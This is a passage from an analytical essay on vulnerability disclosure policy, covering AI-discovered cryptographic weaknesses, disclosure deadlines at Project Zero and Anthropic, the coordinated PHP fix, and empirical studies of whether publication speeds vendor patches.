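Culp's aspirin argument works better here than it did for worms. Banks and hospitals need to move to post-quantum cryptography whatever the details are, and a bare warning is enough for them to start. Secrecy can also help protect messages that have already been intercepted. The NSA has warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later. A patch for an ordinary flaw protects a computer once it is installed, but new encryption can't protect messages recorded under the old kind. Publishing a method of attack could expose those messages even after every organisation had switched.

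However, the secret has to last a long time. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their systems by the first half of 2027. Britain wants the highest-priority systems to move by the end of 2030, and an American executive order of June 2026 gives federal agencies until 2035 to finish, with deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems. Swire's variables seem to weigh against secrecy over such a period, because anyone can study a published cipher in private as often as they like, and defenders need years to replace it. The secret is protected by how few people can do the mathematics, but two companies have already done it independently, and others now know that there is something to find.

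### Withholding a result and stopping the research

Some officials wanted to go further than withholding the findings. The NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency, people familiar with the matter told *The New York Times* (cited in Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). One reason, according to VandeHei, was that intelligence officials feared China could steal the labs' work and use it to advance its own.

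Accounts differ on whether the labs complied. *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (Faisal, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused such research, while VandeHei found it unclear whether all of them had. In their joint statement, the two companies announced no pause and defended testing their models' cryptographic abilities, arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act.

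They cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner, who the day before had published a reply to the calls for restraint. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, accepted that researchers should be careful about disclosing discoveries that threaten deployed systems, particularly when defenders need time to assess them. But she objected to slowing down the research itself. She argued that cryptography is strong because people have spent decades openly trying to break it, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a handful of laboratories. She co-founded Duality Technologies, which sells encryption products, so she has a commercial interest in the subject, but her argument doesn't depend on it.

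Her distinction is useful because the two policies carry different risks. A lab that withholds a result still knows what defenders have to replace. If it stops looking, it gives up that knowledge, and a rival may find the next weakness instead. A pause could still be worthwhile if rivals are most likely to get the method from the labs, and if organisations use the time to switch. It would have to last well beyond the labs' own move in 2027 to protect systems with deadlines in the 2030s, and Goldwasser's doubts about containment matter more the longer it lasts.

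Partial secrecy also caused problems. The first American announcement left readers unsure whether it referred to the lattice papers, and rumours spread online that Anthropic had broken RSA, one of the most widely used ciphers. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. The conflicting warnings unsettled markets, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). A fuller account might have calmed people sooner, but it would also have shown attackers where to look.

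### Secrecy as cover for neglect

The main objection to all these forms of secrecy is that outsiders can't tell whether a vendor is working hard on a fix or doing nothing. Culp asked researchers to restrain themselves but set no deadline for vendors to deliver a patch, and SCO had already shown in 1994 what can happen without one.

Secrecy also lets a vendor dispute that a flaw is serious. In 2001 the researcher Niels Ferguson found a flaw in Intel's system for encrypting digital video, but kept the details to himself because he feared prosecution under American copyright law. Intel called the attack theoretical and said the system was secure. As Schneier pointed out, buyers could only choose whether to trust Ferguson or Intel.

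Defenders of secrecy can answer that neglect justifies setting a deadline or appointing a referee, neither of which requires publishing an exploit. This is a good answer for an ordinary flaw with a single vendor, but it is harder to apply to the cryptographic weaknesses, because thousands of organisations have to act and no single vendor can act for them. Whitehouse complained that some organisations wrongly treated the existing deadlines as optional. He noted that post-quantum encryption already protects about 70% of British internet traffic, so much of the remaining work falls to organisations that have been slow to move. They now have to judge the urgency without seeing the evidence. The NSA has told operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up immediately, while the British agency has left its timetable unchanged.

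An agency that decides which flaws stay secret may have interests of its own. The NSA protects American communications and breaks foreign ones, so an unpublished weakness in a common cipher can be useful to it. It is considering security clearances for sensitive cryptography work and limits on what commercial AI users can do, according to The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*. Faisal, citing Reuters, adds that the proposals would also give the agency a first look at significant code-breaking results. That might let it warn defenders sooner, but outsiders would have no way to check whether it had done so.

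## The case for private reports with a deadline

Coordinated disclosure deals with neglect by putting a time limit on secrecy. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026), written to reassure people who have just received a private report, calls it "a head start".

Supporters of private reports with a deadline agree with Culp that publishing before a patch exists helps attackers, and with Schneier that vendors are slow to fix flaws without pressure. They would rather not publish before there is a patch, but they want the vendor to believe that they will, as SCO believed 8lgm's threat in 1994. The deadline also has to be realistic, because one that no vendor can meet amounts to full disclosure with a delay.

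### Why vendors are too slow

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) uses an economic model to show when the threat of publication should help. In the model, a public body such as CERT/CC decides how long to wait before publishing a flaw, and the vendor decides when to release its patch.

A vendor takes t days to patch a flaw. The cost of patching, C(t), falls as t grows because a rushed patch pulls programmers off other work. Customers' losses from attacks, L(t), rise with t because attackers have longer to find and use the flaw. The vendor bears only a share k of those losses, mostly through lost sales and a damaged reputation, so it picks the t that minimises C(t) + kL(t). The best t for the vendor and customers together minimises C(t) + L(t).

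The vendor delays its patch until another day would save it no more than it would lose, which happens when −C′(t) = kL′(t). To account for everyone's losses, it should patch when −C′(t) = L′(t). If k is below 1, the vendor gives too little weight to the losses from waiting and patches too late.

Suppose that patching a flaw within t days costs the vendor $3.6 million divided by t, that customers lose $1,000 for each day without a patch, and that the vendor bears a ninth of that loss. On day 60, waiting one more day would save the vendor $1,000 and cost the customers the same amount, so day 60 is the best date overall. But the vendor's share of the daily loss is only $111, so it waits until day 180, when the saving from another day's delay has fallen to $111.

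A deadline changes the vendor's incentives because attacks become more likely once the flaw is public. The outcome depends on how much customers' daily losses rise after publication and on whether the deadline is realistic.

| Policy | Patch released | Cost of patching | Customers' losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deadline | Day 180 | $20,000 | $180,000 | $200,000 |
| 60 days; daily losses rise tenfold on publication | Day 60 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $120,000 |
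| 60 days; daily losses rise fivefold | Day 80 | $45,000 | $162,000 | $207,000 |
| 20 days; daily losses rise tenfold | Day 57 | $63,000 | $389,000 | $452,000 |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate a general rule. A deadline set at the best date works if publication multiplies the daily losses by at least 1/k, which is nine here. If the multiple is smaller, the vendor misses the deadline and customers suffer the attacks anyway, so in this example everyone is slightly worse off than with no deadline. A deadline that is much too short does far more damage, because the vendor can't economically meet it and the flaw stays public for weeks without a patch.

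The threat to publish a flaw puts pressure on the vendor because publication would endanger its customers and embarrass the company. Bad headlines can make a vendor hurry even if few attacks follow. Ideally, a finder would choose a threat that would harm the vendor a lot and its customers little.

The model also assumes that whoever sets the deadline knows both cost curves. Nobody does, so organisations apply the same one or two round-number deadlines to every flaw. Arora and his co-authors assumed that disclosure policy affects the quality of a patch too. A vendor may meet its deadline by testing less, as SCO did with its preliminary patches.

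### A go-between with no reason to leak

During the embargo, someone besides the vendor knows about the flaw, and that person's interests matter. In the early 2000s, companies such as iDefense began paying finders for flaws and selling the information to subscribers, who could protect themselves before everyone else. Kannan and Telang (2005) concluded in *Market for Software Vulnerabilities?* that an unregulated private market almost always leaves users worse off than CERT/CC's unpaid system, and usually worse off than no market at all, even though paying finders should uncover more flaws.

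In their model, a finder and an attacker race to discover the same flaw. If the finder is first, a private broker buys the flaw and warns its subscribers. The broker can then keep the details secret or leak them, and leaking is more profitable. Suppose the finder and the attacker each have a 20% chance of discovering the flaw during the software's life. If the broker keeps the details secret, its warning is useful only if the attacker would later have found the flaw too, which has a 2% chance of happening. If it leaks them, every flaw it buys is used to attack non-subscribers. A subscription then has an 18% chance of averting an attack, so the broker can charge nine times as much. At the fee that maximises its profit, only the third of users with the most to lose subscribe.

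A real broker might be better than the one in the model, which is a monopolist, faces no legal penalty for leaking, and sets its prices only once, so it never has to worry that finders and vendors will stop dealing with it. But even a broker that was forbidden to leak did better than CERT/CC only under certain conditions, and did worse when volunteers already reported enough flaws without pay. Kannan and Telang preferred a publicly funded body that would pay finders and tell everyone about the flaws. The payments would also discourage attackers, who would be less likely to find a flaw first.

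This strengthens Levy's complaint about the sale of advance notice. The holder of an unpublished flaw should not earn more when outsiders are in danger. A vendor that pays a bug bounty for flaws in its own product has no such incentive to leave outsiders in danger, though it may still be slow to fix the flaws.

### From 45 days to 90

In October 2000, CERT/CC adopted a general deadline of 45 days from the first report, after which it would publish a flaw whether or not the vendors had a patch. It made exceptions for flaws that attackers were already using or that required a change to a technical standard. The plan for the 2001 Common Desktop Environment flaw fits this rule, since 45 days from the notification would have ended on 13 December.

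Google's researchers adopted deadlines later, after letting vendors choose the publication date for more than a decade. Project Zero is the Google team that has searched for flaws in widely used software since 2014. According to its policy FAQ (2019), many fixes had taken over six months and some never came. Project Zero gave vendors 90 days. In February 2015 it added a grace period of up to 14 days for vendors whose patch was nearly ready, after one company's regular monthly release fell two days past the deadline.

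In 2021 the rule became "90+30". If the vendor released a patch within 90 days, Project Zero waited another 30 days before publishing the details, so that users had time to install it. Otherwise, it published the details on day 90. Flaws that attackers were already exploiting had a seven-day deadline.

Project Zero seldom had to publish a flaw before a patch was available. By July 2025 it had done so for 95 of 2,131 flaws, or about 4.5%. Vendors patched 238 flaws during the grace period, which suggests that some of them took as long as they were allowed. The team extended its deadlines in only ten cases. The best known was Spectre and Meltdown, a family of processor flaws that took 216 days to resolve.

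Project Zero also argued that users suffered little short-term harm when it occasionally published an unpatched flaw. A report typically covered only one of the flaws that a real attack has to combine, and anyone skilled enough to supply the rest could probably have found another way in. This argument depended on exploits being hard to write. If it was right, vendors were responding mainly to embarrassment, or to the fear of attacks that seldom came.

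### The shorter deadlines of November 2026

AI can make a quick patch cheaper, and it makes waiting more dangerous because attackers can use it to find the same flaw. If AI halved the cost of patching in the earlier example and doubled the customers' daily losses, the best date would move from day 60 to day 30.

On 13 November 2026, Project Zero announced new rules, which Silvanovich (2026) named "Full X" in *Policy and Disclosure*. The team now publishes each flaw a fixed number of days after reporting it, regardless of when the patch arrives. The deadline is currently 90 days and will fall to 60 on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028. Project Zero has also dropped the grace period and the extra 30 days for installing patches.

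| If the vendor releases its patch on | Publication under 90+30 | Full 90 | Full 60 | Full 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 10 | Day 40 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30 |
| Day 45 | Day 75 | Day 90 | Day 60 | Day 30, before the patch |
| Day 85 | Day 115 | Day 90 | Day 60, before the patch | Day 30, before the patch |

Under Full 90, if a vendor patches a product on day 10, users have 80 days to install the patch before the details are published, compared with 30 under the old rule. If the vendor waits until day 85, they have five days. A slow vendor therefore leaves its own customers less time to install the patch, which gives it a reason to finish early that it didn't have under the old rule.

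Silvanovich gave several reasons for the change. Attackers find and exploit flaws faster with AI, and two parties are more likely to find the same one (the evidence is in "How long a flaw can stay secret"). Attackers can also work out a flaw from its patch so quickly that she considers it reasonable, though imperfect, to assume they need no time. On that assumption, withholding the details after a patch gives users a false sense of secrecy.

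Project Zero also had an administrative reason. It now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and it can no longer negotiate with a vendor over each one. It will still track whether a flaw has been fixed, but this won't affect the publication date. The remaining exceptions are for flaws under attack, flaws somebody else has published, and flaws the vendor asks it to publish. The team will also still make rare exceptions like the one for Spectre and Meltdown.

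The vendors that Project Zero consulted objected to shortening the deadline immediately. They feared that this would expose unpatched flaws while they were still improving their processes, that they would have to fix the flaws Project Zero reported before more serious ones, and that some companies would stop trying to meet a deadline they were bound to miss. The 20-day row in the economic example illustrates the last danger. The phased schedule is a sensible response, but it commits Project Zero to 30 days in 2028 before anyone knows how vendors will cope with 60.

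Three days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced a faster change. For flaws the company reports from 1 January 2027, its deadline drops from 90 days to 30 for those of high or critical severity and to 45 for the rest. If a maintainer doesn't respond, Anthropic will aim to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days rather than 30. Flaws under attack keep their seven-day deadline, and reports already in progress keep their old deadlines.

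The company argued that two assumptions behind the 90-day norm no longer hold: that people write fixes at human speed, and that nobody else is likely to find the same flaw. It will negotiate a separate schedule for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, and for flaws that require a change to a technical standard. The new deadlines don't cover AI findings that no human has reviewed.

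Anthropic also disclosed that some of its serious reports had passed the old 90-day deadline and were still unpublished. It is giving those maintainers another 30 days. The extension may be kind to their users, but every deadline that passes without consequences makes the next one less believable. Anthropic's shorter deadlines will pressure vendors only if it enforces them more strictly than the old one.

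After a patch, Anthropic will still wait 30 days before sharing full technical details, down from 45, while Project Zero no longer waits at all. Attackers differ in their skill and in the models they can afford, so a delay still protects users from the less capable ones. Anthropic's shorter wait therefore seems reasonable until every attacker can reconstruct a flaw from its patch within hours. Project Zero's policy would then be right, because a delay would keep information only from defenders.

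They also treat severity differently. Silvanovich argued that a flaw's severity doesn't affect how likely attackers are to discover it. Even if that is true, expected losses also depend on the damage, so a less damaging flaw justifies a longer wait. The difference matters less for Project Zero, which reports only serious flaws, and a single deadline is easier to automate.

### Flaws that many companies must fix together

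A single deadline is hardest to apply when one flaw affects thousands of products. In August 2026 the security company Calif, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, found a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language used by a large majority of websites. A second company, Wiz, independently found that flaw and another. PHP's maintainers, OpenAI and several security firms then spent about two months preparing fixes in private.

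OpenAI turned the experience into a five-stage plan in October, which Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, summarised:

1. Maintainers, researchers and technical partners confirm the flaw, write a fix and use AI models to look for ways around it.
2. Organisations that protect many users get early notice. A software distributor can adapt the fix to older versions, and a security company can write filters that block attacks.
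3. The group brings in governments. For PHP these included the White House, CISA and international partners.
4. Once the fix and the publication plan are settled, maintainers tell more distributors, service providers and operators.
5. After the patch is out, the group publishes guidance and helps operators install it.

The maintainers decide which organisations to tell early by considering how many people each one protects, how much time it needs and whether it can keep a secret. The group revisits the schedule if attackers start using the flaw, if news of it leaks, if a public patch reveals it or if work on the fix stalls.

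The plan has no fixed deadline, and OpenAI asked maintainers and others how long the secrecy should last. The PHP flaw shows why a limit is hard to set. Even with help from a leading AI company, the response took two months, about twice as long as Anthropic will normally allow for a critical flaw. Yet Wiz found the flaw independently, so an attacker could also have found it during that time.

Early notice also carries risks. If 50 organisations know of a flaw and each has a 1% chance of leaking it, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will. Project Zero declines by default to share its reports with affected third parties because it has seen such arrangements lead to leaks and slower patches. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*, reported that the PHP group nearly kept the secret, but the process broke down at the moment of release and companies around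 the world rushed to install the patches. Many sites had gone offline beforehand as a precaution.

A few weeks later a security company published its account of another serious flaw about six hours before the vendor's patch. In *Your Embargo-Breaking Blog Post Isn’t Security Research. It’s Marketing Bullshit*, the researcher Space Rogue (2026) blamed the hunger for publicity. His employer had spent the embargo preparing protections for its customers. He pointed out that an embargo is only an agreement and depends on trust. In *PHP2Shell*, Moussouris (2026) compared the PHP case to a flaw that Dan Kaminsky found in the internet's domain name system, one that many vendors had to coordinate to patch in 2008. She expects many more such cases now that people are using AI to examine the same foundational code.

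Some governments require companies to tell them about flaws. Under Chinese rules in force since September 2021, a vendor must report a flaw in its product to the industry ministry within two days of learning about it. The rules also generally forbid finders from publishing a flaw before a patch exists, or giving unpublished details to foreign organisations other than the vendor. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act imposes a narrower duty from September 2026. A manufacturer that learns attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send a warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency.

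Critics worry that such reports give governments stores of unpatched flaws, which spies could steal or the governments' own hackers could use. This objection is stronger against the Chinese rule, which covers flaws that attackers may not know about yet. Under the European rule, at least one attacker already knows the flaw, so the added risk is that others will learn of it. But a government that knows about an attack can warn other victims.

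### Volunteers and the volume of reports

The theory of deadlines assumes that a vendor could patch faster and chooses not to, but many open-source maintainers are unpaid and can't. Hendrix and Faler (2026) noted in *Bugmageddon?* that the number of flaws published in 2026 had passed 100,000 by 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. When OpenAI launched a programme to help maintainers in June, it acknowledged in *Patch the Planet* (2026) that many of them were already sorting through more reports with the same limited time and resources.

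A deadline can't give a volunteer maintainer more hours. It can only move one report ahead of another, and if every finder sets a deadline, even that effect disappears. A volunteer also doesn't lose sales when users suffer. Anthropic promises to include a patch or workaround with its reports where possible and to agree on a manageable pace before sending many to one project. This addresses the shortage of time better than a shorter deadline does, though somebody still has to check and test what Anthropic sends. Speed carries risks for large companies too. Hendrix and Faler described outages in November at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation authority, among others, which suggested that hurried patching was breaking systems.

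Some maintainers have begun to question whether reports should be embargoed at all. Stanley (2026), who handles reports for several large projects, wrote in April in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that their private process was "bursting at the seams". Managing so many secrets at once led to accidents that broke embargoes before the fixes were ready. Developers were also pasting embargoed reports into public AI services to get help with them. He wrote that a much larger community could help if he made reports public on arrival. He was tempted to assume that anyone could rediscover a flaw found with AI, which would make hiding it pointless.

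Stanley's colleagues gave him reasons for caution. They estimated that what people type into an AI service takes about six months to reach a new model, which is longer than his projects' 90-day limit. AI searches also cost money, so a flaw that one person found with AI isn't necessarily easy for the next person to find. Replying on the same mailing list, Dahlman (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, distinguished a flaw that a small model can find on a home computer from one that took tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing to find. He added that dropping the embargo wouldn't reduce the work, because maintainers would face more emergencies, each interrupting the fixes already under way. Stanley settled for telling his colleagues to avoid embargoes unless necessary.

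Other projects have gone further. In October, the makers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that reports of low- and medium-severity flaws should go straight to their public list of bugs. Bressers (2026), in *Dear Open Source Developers*, urged others to follow. He pointed out that secrecy makes a flaw harder to fix, because a maintainer can't use the project's public code store, automatic tests or volunteer reviewers without revealing it. Anthropic's policy keeps less severe flaws secret for longer than severe ones, while curl's makes them public immediately. Both policies are defensible, since a minor flaw does little harm either way, and for an overworked volunteer, saving effort probably matters more. Bressers described his own case for openness as speculation, and he conceded that a critical flaw left public for months might help attackers.

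The maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, chose a compromise between secrecy and full disclosure. Rudra (2026), in *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences*, reported on 1 December that they treat every bug found with AI's help as public from the start because, they say, several researchers tend to find the same bug within a single day. The finder posts the fix openly, where automatic tests and reviewers can examine it, but sends the code that triggers the bug to the maintainers privately. For other flaws, the usual limit on secrecy is seven days.

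This gets a tested fix into the kernel sooner, but most people get Linux through a distributor or a device maker and have to wait for an update, while attackers can already read the fix. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reported that the developer Anil Madhavapeddy argues AI agents can turn such public clues into working exploits, and that projects therefore need to release updates much faster.

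## Whether publication makes vendors fix flaws faster

Publication probably does make vendors fix flaws faster, but nobody knows by how much. The figure researchers still cite comes from flaws vendors learned about between 2000 and 2003. Most later evidence concerns disclosure deadlines, so it measures the effect of the threat of publication rather than of publication itself.

### Twenty-eight days or sixty-three

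*An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) covers 420 vulnerabilities from the records of CERT/CC and SecurityFocus. The same flaw often affected several vendors, so the researchers counted each pair of a vendor and a flaw, 1,429 in all. A flaw like the one in the Common Desktop Environment, which affected eight vendors, would count as eight pairs.

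Sorting the pairs by whether the flaw became public before the patch, and then comparing the average waits, would make secrecy seem to work better even if publication had no effect. A vendor that patches in five days has usually finished before anyone publishes, so its short wait lowers the average for flaws kept secret until the patch. A slow vendor gives the finder time to lose patience and publish, so its long wait raises the average for flaws published first.

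Arora and colleagues avoided this by allowing a flaw's status to change from secret to public during the wait for a patch. Suppose a vendor hears of a flaw on day 0, somebody publishes it on day 45, and the vendor releases a patch on day 60. The data for that vendor and flaw then include 45 secret days without a patch, followed by 15 public days that end with one.

From days like these they estimated a hazard ratio of 2.45 for publication, which means that a vendor was 2.45 times as likely to release its patch at any given moment once the flaw was public. A vendor with a 2% chance of releasing its patch on a particular day while the flaw was secret would have a chance of about 4.9% once it was public. They expected a patch after 28 days if somebody published the flaw at once and after 63 days if nobody did.

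They also found that open-source vendors responded faster than others, and that vendors responded faster to severe flaws and more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC had not published. The last result fits the theory that vendors hurry to protect their reputations, since customers were unlikely to miss a CERT/CC advisory. But CERT/CC chose which flaws to take on, and it may have chosen ones that vendors would have responded to quickly anyway.

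The researchers checked the main result against a second public data set, of 99 Microsoft flaws, and got a hazard ratio of 3.05. Looking at one company removes the differences between vendors, but only 16 of the 99 flaws had become public before Microsoft patched them. By a standard rule of thumb, a sample that small is compatible with a true ratio from about 1.8 to 5.2. The check therefore supports the direction of the main result but gives little information about its size.

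### Why the estimate could be wrong

The 2010 study was observational, unlike the randomised experiment that Gene Spafford sketched in 1994. People chose what to publish, and their choices may have been related to how soon a patch was coming. A finder who hears that a patch is nearly ready has less reason to hold back, and the patch then follows publication without being caused by it, which would make the estimated effect of publication too high. A finder who publishes because the vendor has stopped answering emails would make it too low. Researchers can adjust for severity or type of vendor, but not for emails they haven't seen.

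In about two thirds of the pairs, the flaw became public immediately. The estimate therefore depends heavily on comparing different flaws, often handled by different people, and much less on what a vendor did when a flaw it had kept secret became public.

The researchers also had to infer many of the dates on which vendors first heard about a flaw. A wrong date can make publication look more effective than it was, as when Christopher Klaus timed SCO's response from 8lgm's announcement and not from its earlier reports. If a private warning is missing from the records, a vendor that began work on a fix because of it will seem to have responded very quickly to publication.

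On the other hand, vendors already faced the threat of publication for many of the "secret" flaws, because of CERT/CC's 45-day deadline. They would probably take longer than 63 days to fix flaws if nobody ever published, so comparing publication with permanent secrecy might show a larger effect.

Even with better dates, the comparison could overstate the effect of publication. Project Zero acknowledges in its policy FAQ that some vendors put off flaws that had no deadline in order to fix the ones it reported. If vendors take programmers off secret flaws to work on public ones, the public flaws get fixed sooner and the secret ones later, and both changes widen the measured gap. A rule that everyone must publish everything would then speed up fixes by less than a hazard ratio of 2.45 implies, because vendors would have no secret flaws to take programmers from.

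### A reanalysis that points both ways

Arora and his colleagues made their data available, and Derek Jones, who writes about evidence in software engineering, fitted his own model to it in Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016). He first plotted the raw data and found that public flaws went unpatched longer than those only the vendor knew about, the opposite of the published result. Jones suggested that finders tended to report the most serious flaws privately and that vendors fixed those first. The sorting problem described above could also produce this pattern.

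He then fitted a model that controlled for severity, year and type of vendor. By his reading, patches took 35% longer on average when finders reported flaws privately. The difference was about 90% for minor flaws and 13% for severe ones. He called the averaging "hand waving" and the fit very poor, since the model explained about 15% of the variation. A later version explained 23% of the variation and gave an average difference of 63%.

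All of these figures are well below what Arora and colleagues found. A more serious problem is that Jones seems to have described his result backwards. He used a Cox model, the standard tool for this kind of data, in which a positive coefficient means that the event, here the release of a patch, happens sooner. His coefficients for open-source vendors and severe flaws are positive, which matches the original finding that both are associated with faster patches. The average effect of private reporting is also positive, which would normally mean that vendors patched privately reported flaws faster.

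The printed coefficients also vary widely by year. For a flaw of average severity, private reporting made a patch about 2.8 times as likely on any given day in 2001 and 1.4 times as likely in 2002, but only 0.7 times as likely in 2003. An effect that changes direction within three years is more likely to come from which flaws people published than from how vendors behave. Jones also evidently used a somewhat different sample, because his model includes 2,081 patches and the original study had only 1,429 pairs. His reanalysis is a good reason not to rely on the exact figure of 2.45, though it doesn't overturn the earlier result.

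### What happened when finders set deadlines

A policy change at the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), which buys flaws from finders and reports them to vendors, allowed a cleaner test. Until August 2010, ZDI waited to publish for as long as the vendor liked. It then announced that it would publish after six months, whether or not there was a patch. McQueen, Wright and Wellman (2011), in *Are Vulnerability Disclosure Deadlines Justified?*, compared flaws that ZDI reported shortly after the announcement with flaws it had reported six to nine months before it. For every flaw in the earlier group, the first six months after the report had passed without a deadline.

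| | Reported before the deadline existed | Reported just after |
|---|---|---|
| Number of flaws | 56 | 81 |
| Median time to patch or publication | 190 days | 118 days |
| No patch within six months | 29 (52%) | 21 (26%) |
| Announced without a patch | 1 | 12 |

The share of late patches halved, and chance alone would produce a difference that large about once in a thousand tries. The organisation and its way of working were the same in both periods, so this is better evidence for the effect of deadlines than the 2010 study is for the effect of publication. It is still a before-and-after comparison over less than a year, and something else could have changed.

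At the old rate, about 42 of the 81 flaws would have missed the six-month mark, and the deadline seems to have gotten about 21 of those fixed in time. But it also led ZDI to announce about 11 more flaws without a patch than it otherwise would have, roughly one for every two extra flaws fixed in time. Whether this trade-off was worthwhile depends on how much harm the exposed flaws did, which the researchers did not measure.

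The evidence for shorter deadlines is weaker. *Software Vulnerabilities* (Wright, 2014), a thesis that extended this work, found no evidence that deadlines under six months were effective. But *Software Flaw Disclosure Deadlines Raise Vendor-Researcher Tensions* (Lemos, 2015) reports that ZDI shortened its deadline to 120 days, and that its manager, Brian Gorenc, said nine years of the programme's data showed vendors adapting quickly to deadlines. Microsoft's Chris Betz objected that releasing information early puts undue pressure on an already complicated technical environment.

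Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, have since measured how long vendors took to fix flaws under the new limit. In a sample of 1,417 ZDI advisories, the median was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. It had already been 118 days in late 2010, when the limit was six months. The two samples are not strictly comparable, but cutting the limit by a third doesn't seem to have made the typical fix much faster. It may have sped up the slowest fixes more, which a median wouldn't show.

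### Project Zero's own numbers

Project Zero sets an even shorter deadline, and the vendors it reports flaws to fix them faster. Its FAQ reports that one unnamed vendor's response time for flaws in the same product improved by 40% over seven years, and that another, also unnamed, doubled the frequency of its security updates because of the policy. The first vendor may have improved because it hired more people or built better testing tools, and Project Zero has no similar vendor without a deadline to compare it with.

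Some of the early figures overstate how quickly vendors fixed flaws. Google (2015) announced that vendors had fixed 85% of 154 Project Zero flaws within 90 days. Among flaws both filed and fixed since 1 October 2014, the share was 95%. This second figure covers only four and a half months, so it leaves out flaws that took longer than that to fix.

Schoen (2022) treated later data more carefully and reported that the average time to a fix fell from 67 days for flaws reported in 2019 to 54 in 2020 and 52 in 2021. About two thirds of the drop between 2019 and 2021 comes from a miscellaneous group of more than 40 vendors, and Schoen warned that Project Zero's researchers might have looked at different targets in that group. For Apple, Microsoft, Google and Linux together, the average fell only from about 68 days to 62 with each vendor's share of the reports held constant. Schoen also suspected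 that vendors give Project Zero's reports special treatment because they trust them and know that the team will publish.

A 2020 policy change at Project Zero tested more directly whether vendors respond to incentives. That year, the team used nearly the same rule as the "Full 90" of November 2026, which gives vendors a reason to patch early. Willis (2021) wrote that the team "didn't observe a significant shift in patch development timelines", and the team replaced the rule.

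That is hard to reconcile with Schoen's figures, which show the largest improvement in 2020. The vendors' individual averages suggest that both could be right. Google's average fell from 49 days to 22, but Microsoft's rose from 85 to 87, and a team that gets many of its fixes from Microsoft would not have noticed a general change. Either way, the trial gives little reason to expect much from the incentive in Full 90 on its own. There is more reason to expect an effect from the cuts to 60 and 30 days, because vendors will have to change their current habits to meet them.

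Those habits often involve releasing fixes rather than writing them. Schoen could time each stage for 75 flaws in three open-source browser projects. On average, developers had a fix in their public code 8.8 days after the report, and users waited another 37.3 days to receive it. For WebKit, the engine behind Apple's Safari, the second stage took 61 days. Pressure on the programmers could save a week at most. Releasing updates more often would save more time, so the vendor that doubled its update frequency probably shows what deadlines can achieve better than any average does.

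### What an announcement costs the vendor

All of this assumes that publication hurts vendors enough to matter to them. Telang and Wattal (2005) tested that assumption using share prices in *Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on the Market Value of Software Vendors*. They collected 146 announcements of flaws in the products of 18 listed companies between January 1999 and May 2004. For each announcement, they used the previous months' trading to predict how the vendor's shares would move that day given the market's movement, then compared the prediction with the actual change.

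On average, the shares did 0.63% worse than predicted, a loss of about $860 million in market value per announcement. The drop was about 0.8 percentage points larger when the vendor had no patch ready, as in three quarters of the announcements. It was also larger for severe flaws and for flaws that could expose confidential information. The size of the drop did not depend on whether an outsider or the vendor had found the flaw.

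So a vendor has something to lose from publication, and more to lose if it has no patch ready. It is less clear how much this worries executives. When Telang and Wattal looked at longer periods, from two to eleven days, the losses were no longer statistically significant at the 5% level. Longer periods include a lot of unrelated price movement, so this doesn't prove that the shares recovered, but it leaves open whether the damage lasts. Microsoft also accounted for more than 40% of the announcements, and the study did not check whether the vendors that suffered losses patched any faster.

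Temizkan, Kumar and colleagues (2012), in *Patch Release Behaviors of Software Vendors in Response to Vulnerabilities*, found that vendors also patched faster when they faced pressure from legislation. A law can apply that pressure without revealing flaws to attackers.

### Why there is so little newer evidence

Since 2010, few researchers have tried to isolate the effect of publication. *Merchants of Vulnerabilities* (2024), a paper on bug bounties, cites the 2010 study as evidence that disclosure speeds up patching. Most newer work measures how long fixes take without estimating the effect of publication.

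One obstacle is that the necessary dates are missing. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) combined open, machine-readable records on more than 3,700 vulnerabilities with evidence of exploitation. None of the records included the date the flaw was reported to its vendor, so vendors' response times could not be calculated. Only about 16% included a patch date.

Disclosure practice has also changed. Most flaws in the 2000–2003 sample became public immediately, whereas 78% of those in the sample behind *Discovery of Timeline and Crowd Reaction of Software Vulnerability Disclosures* (2024) became public only after the vendor had released a fix. This is good for users, but it leaves researchers with fewer cases of early publication to study. The remaining cases are unusual ones in which a deadline ran out, a secret leaked or the vendor ignored the finder.

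The limited newer evidence doesn't suggest that publicity reliably produces a patch. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026) cites a study of Python packages in which 41% of flaws were fixed only after they became public, with a median delay of two months. Volunteers with little time maintain many such packages.

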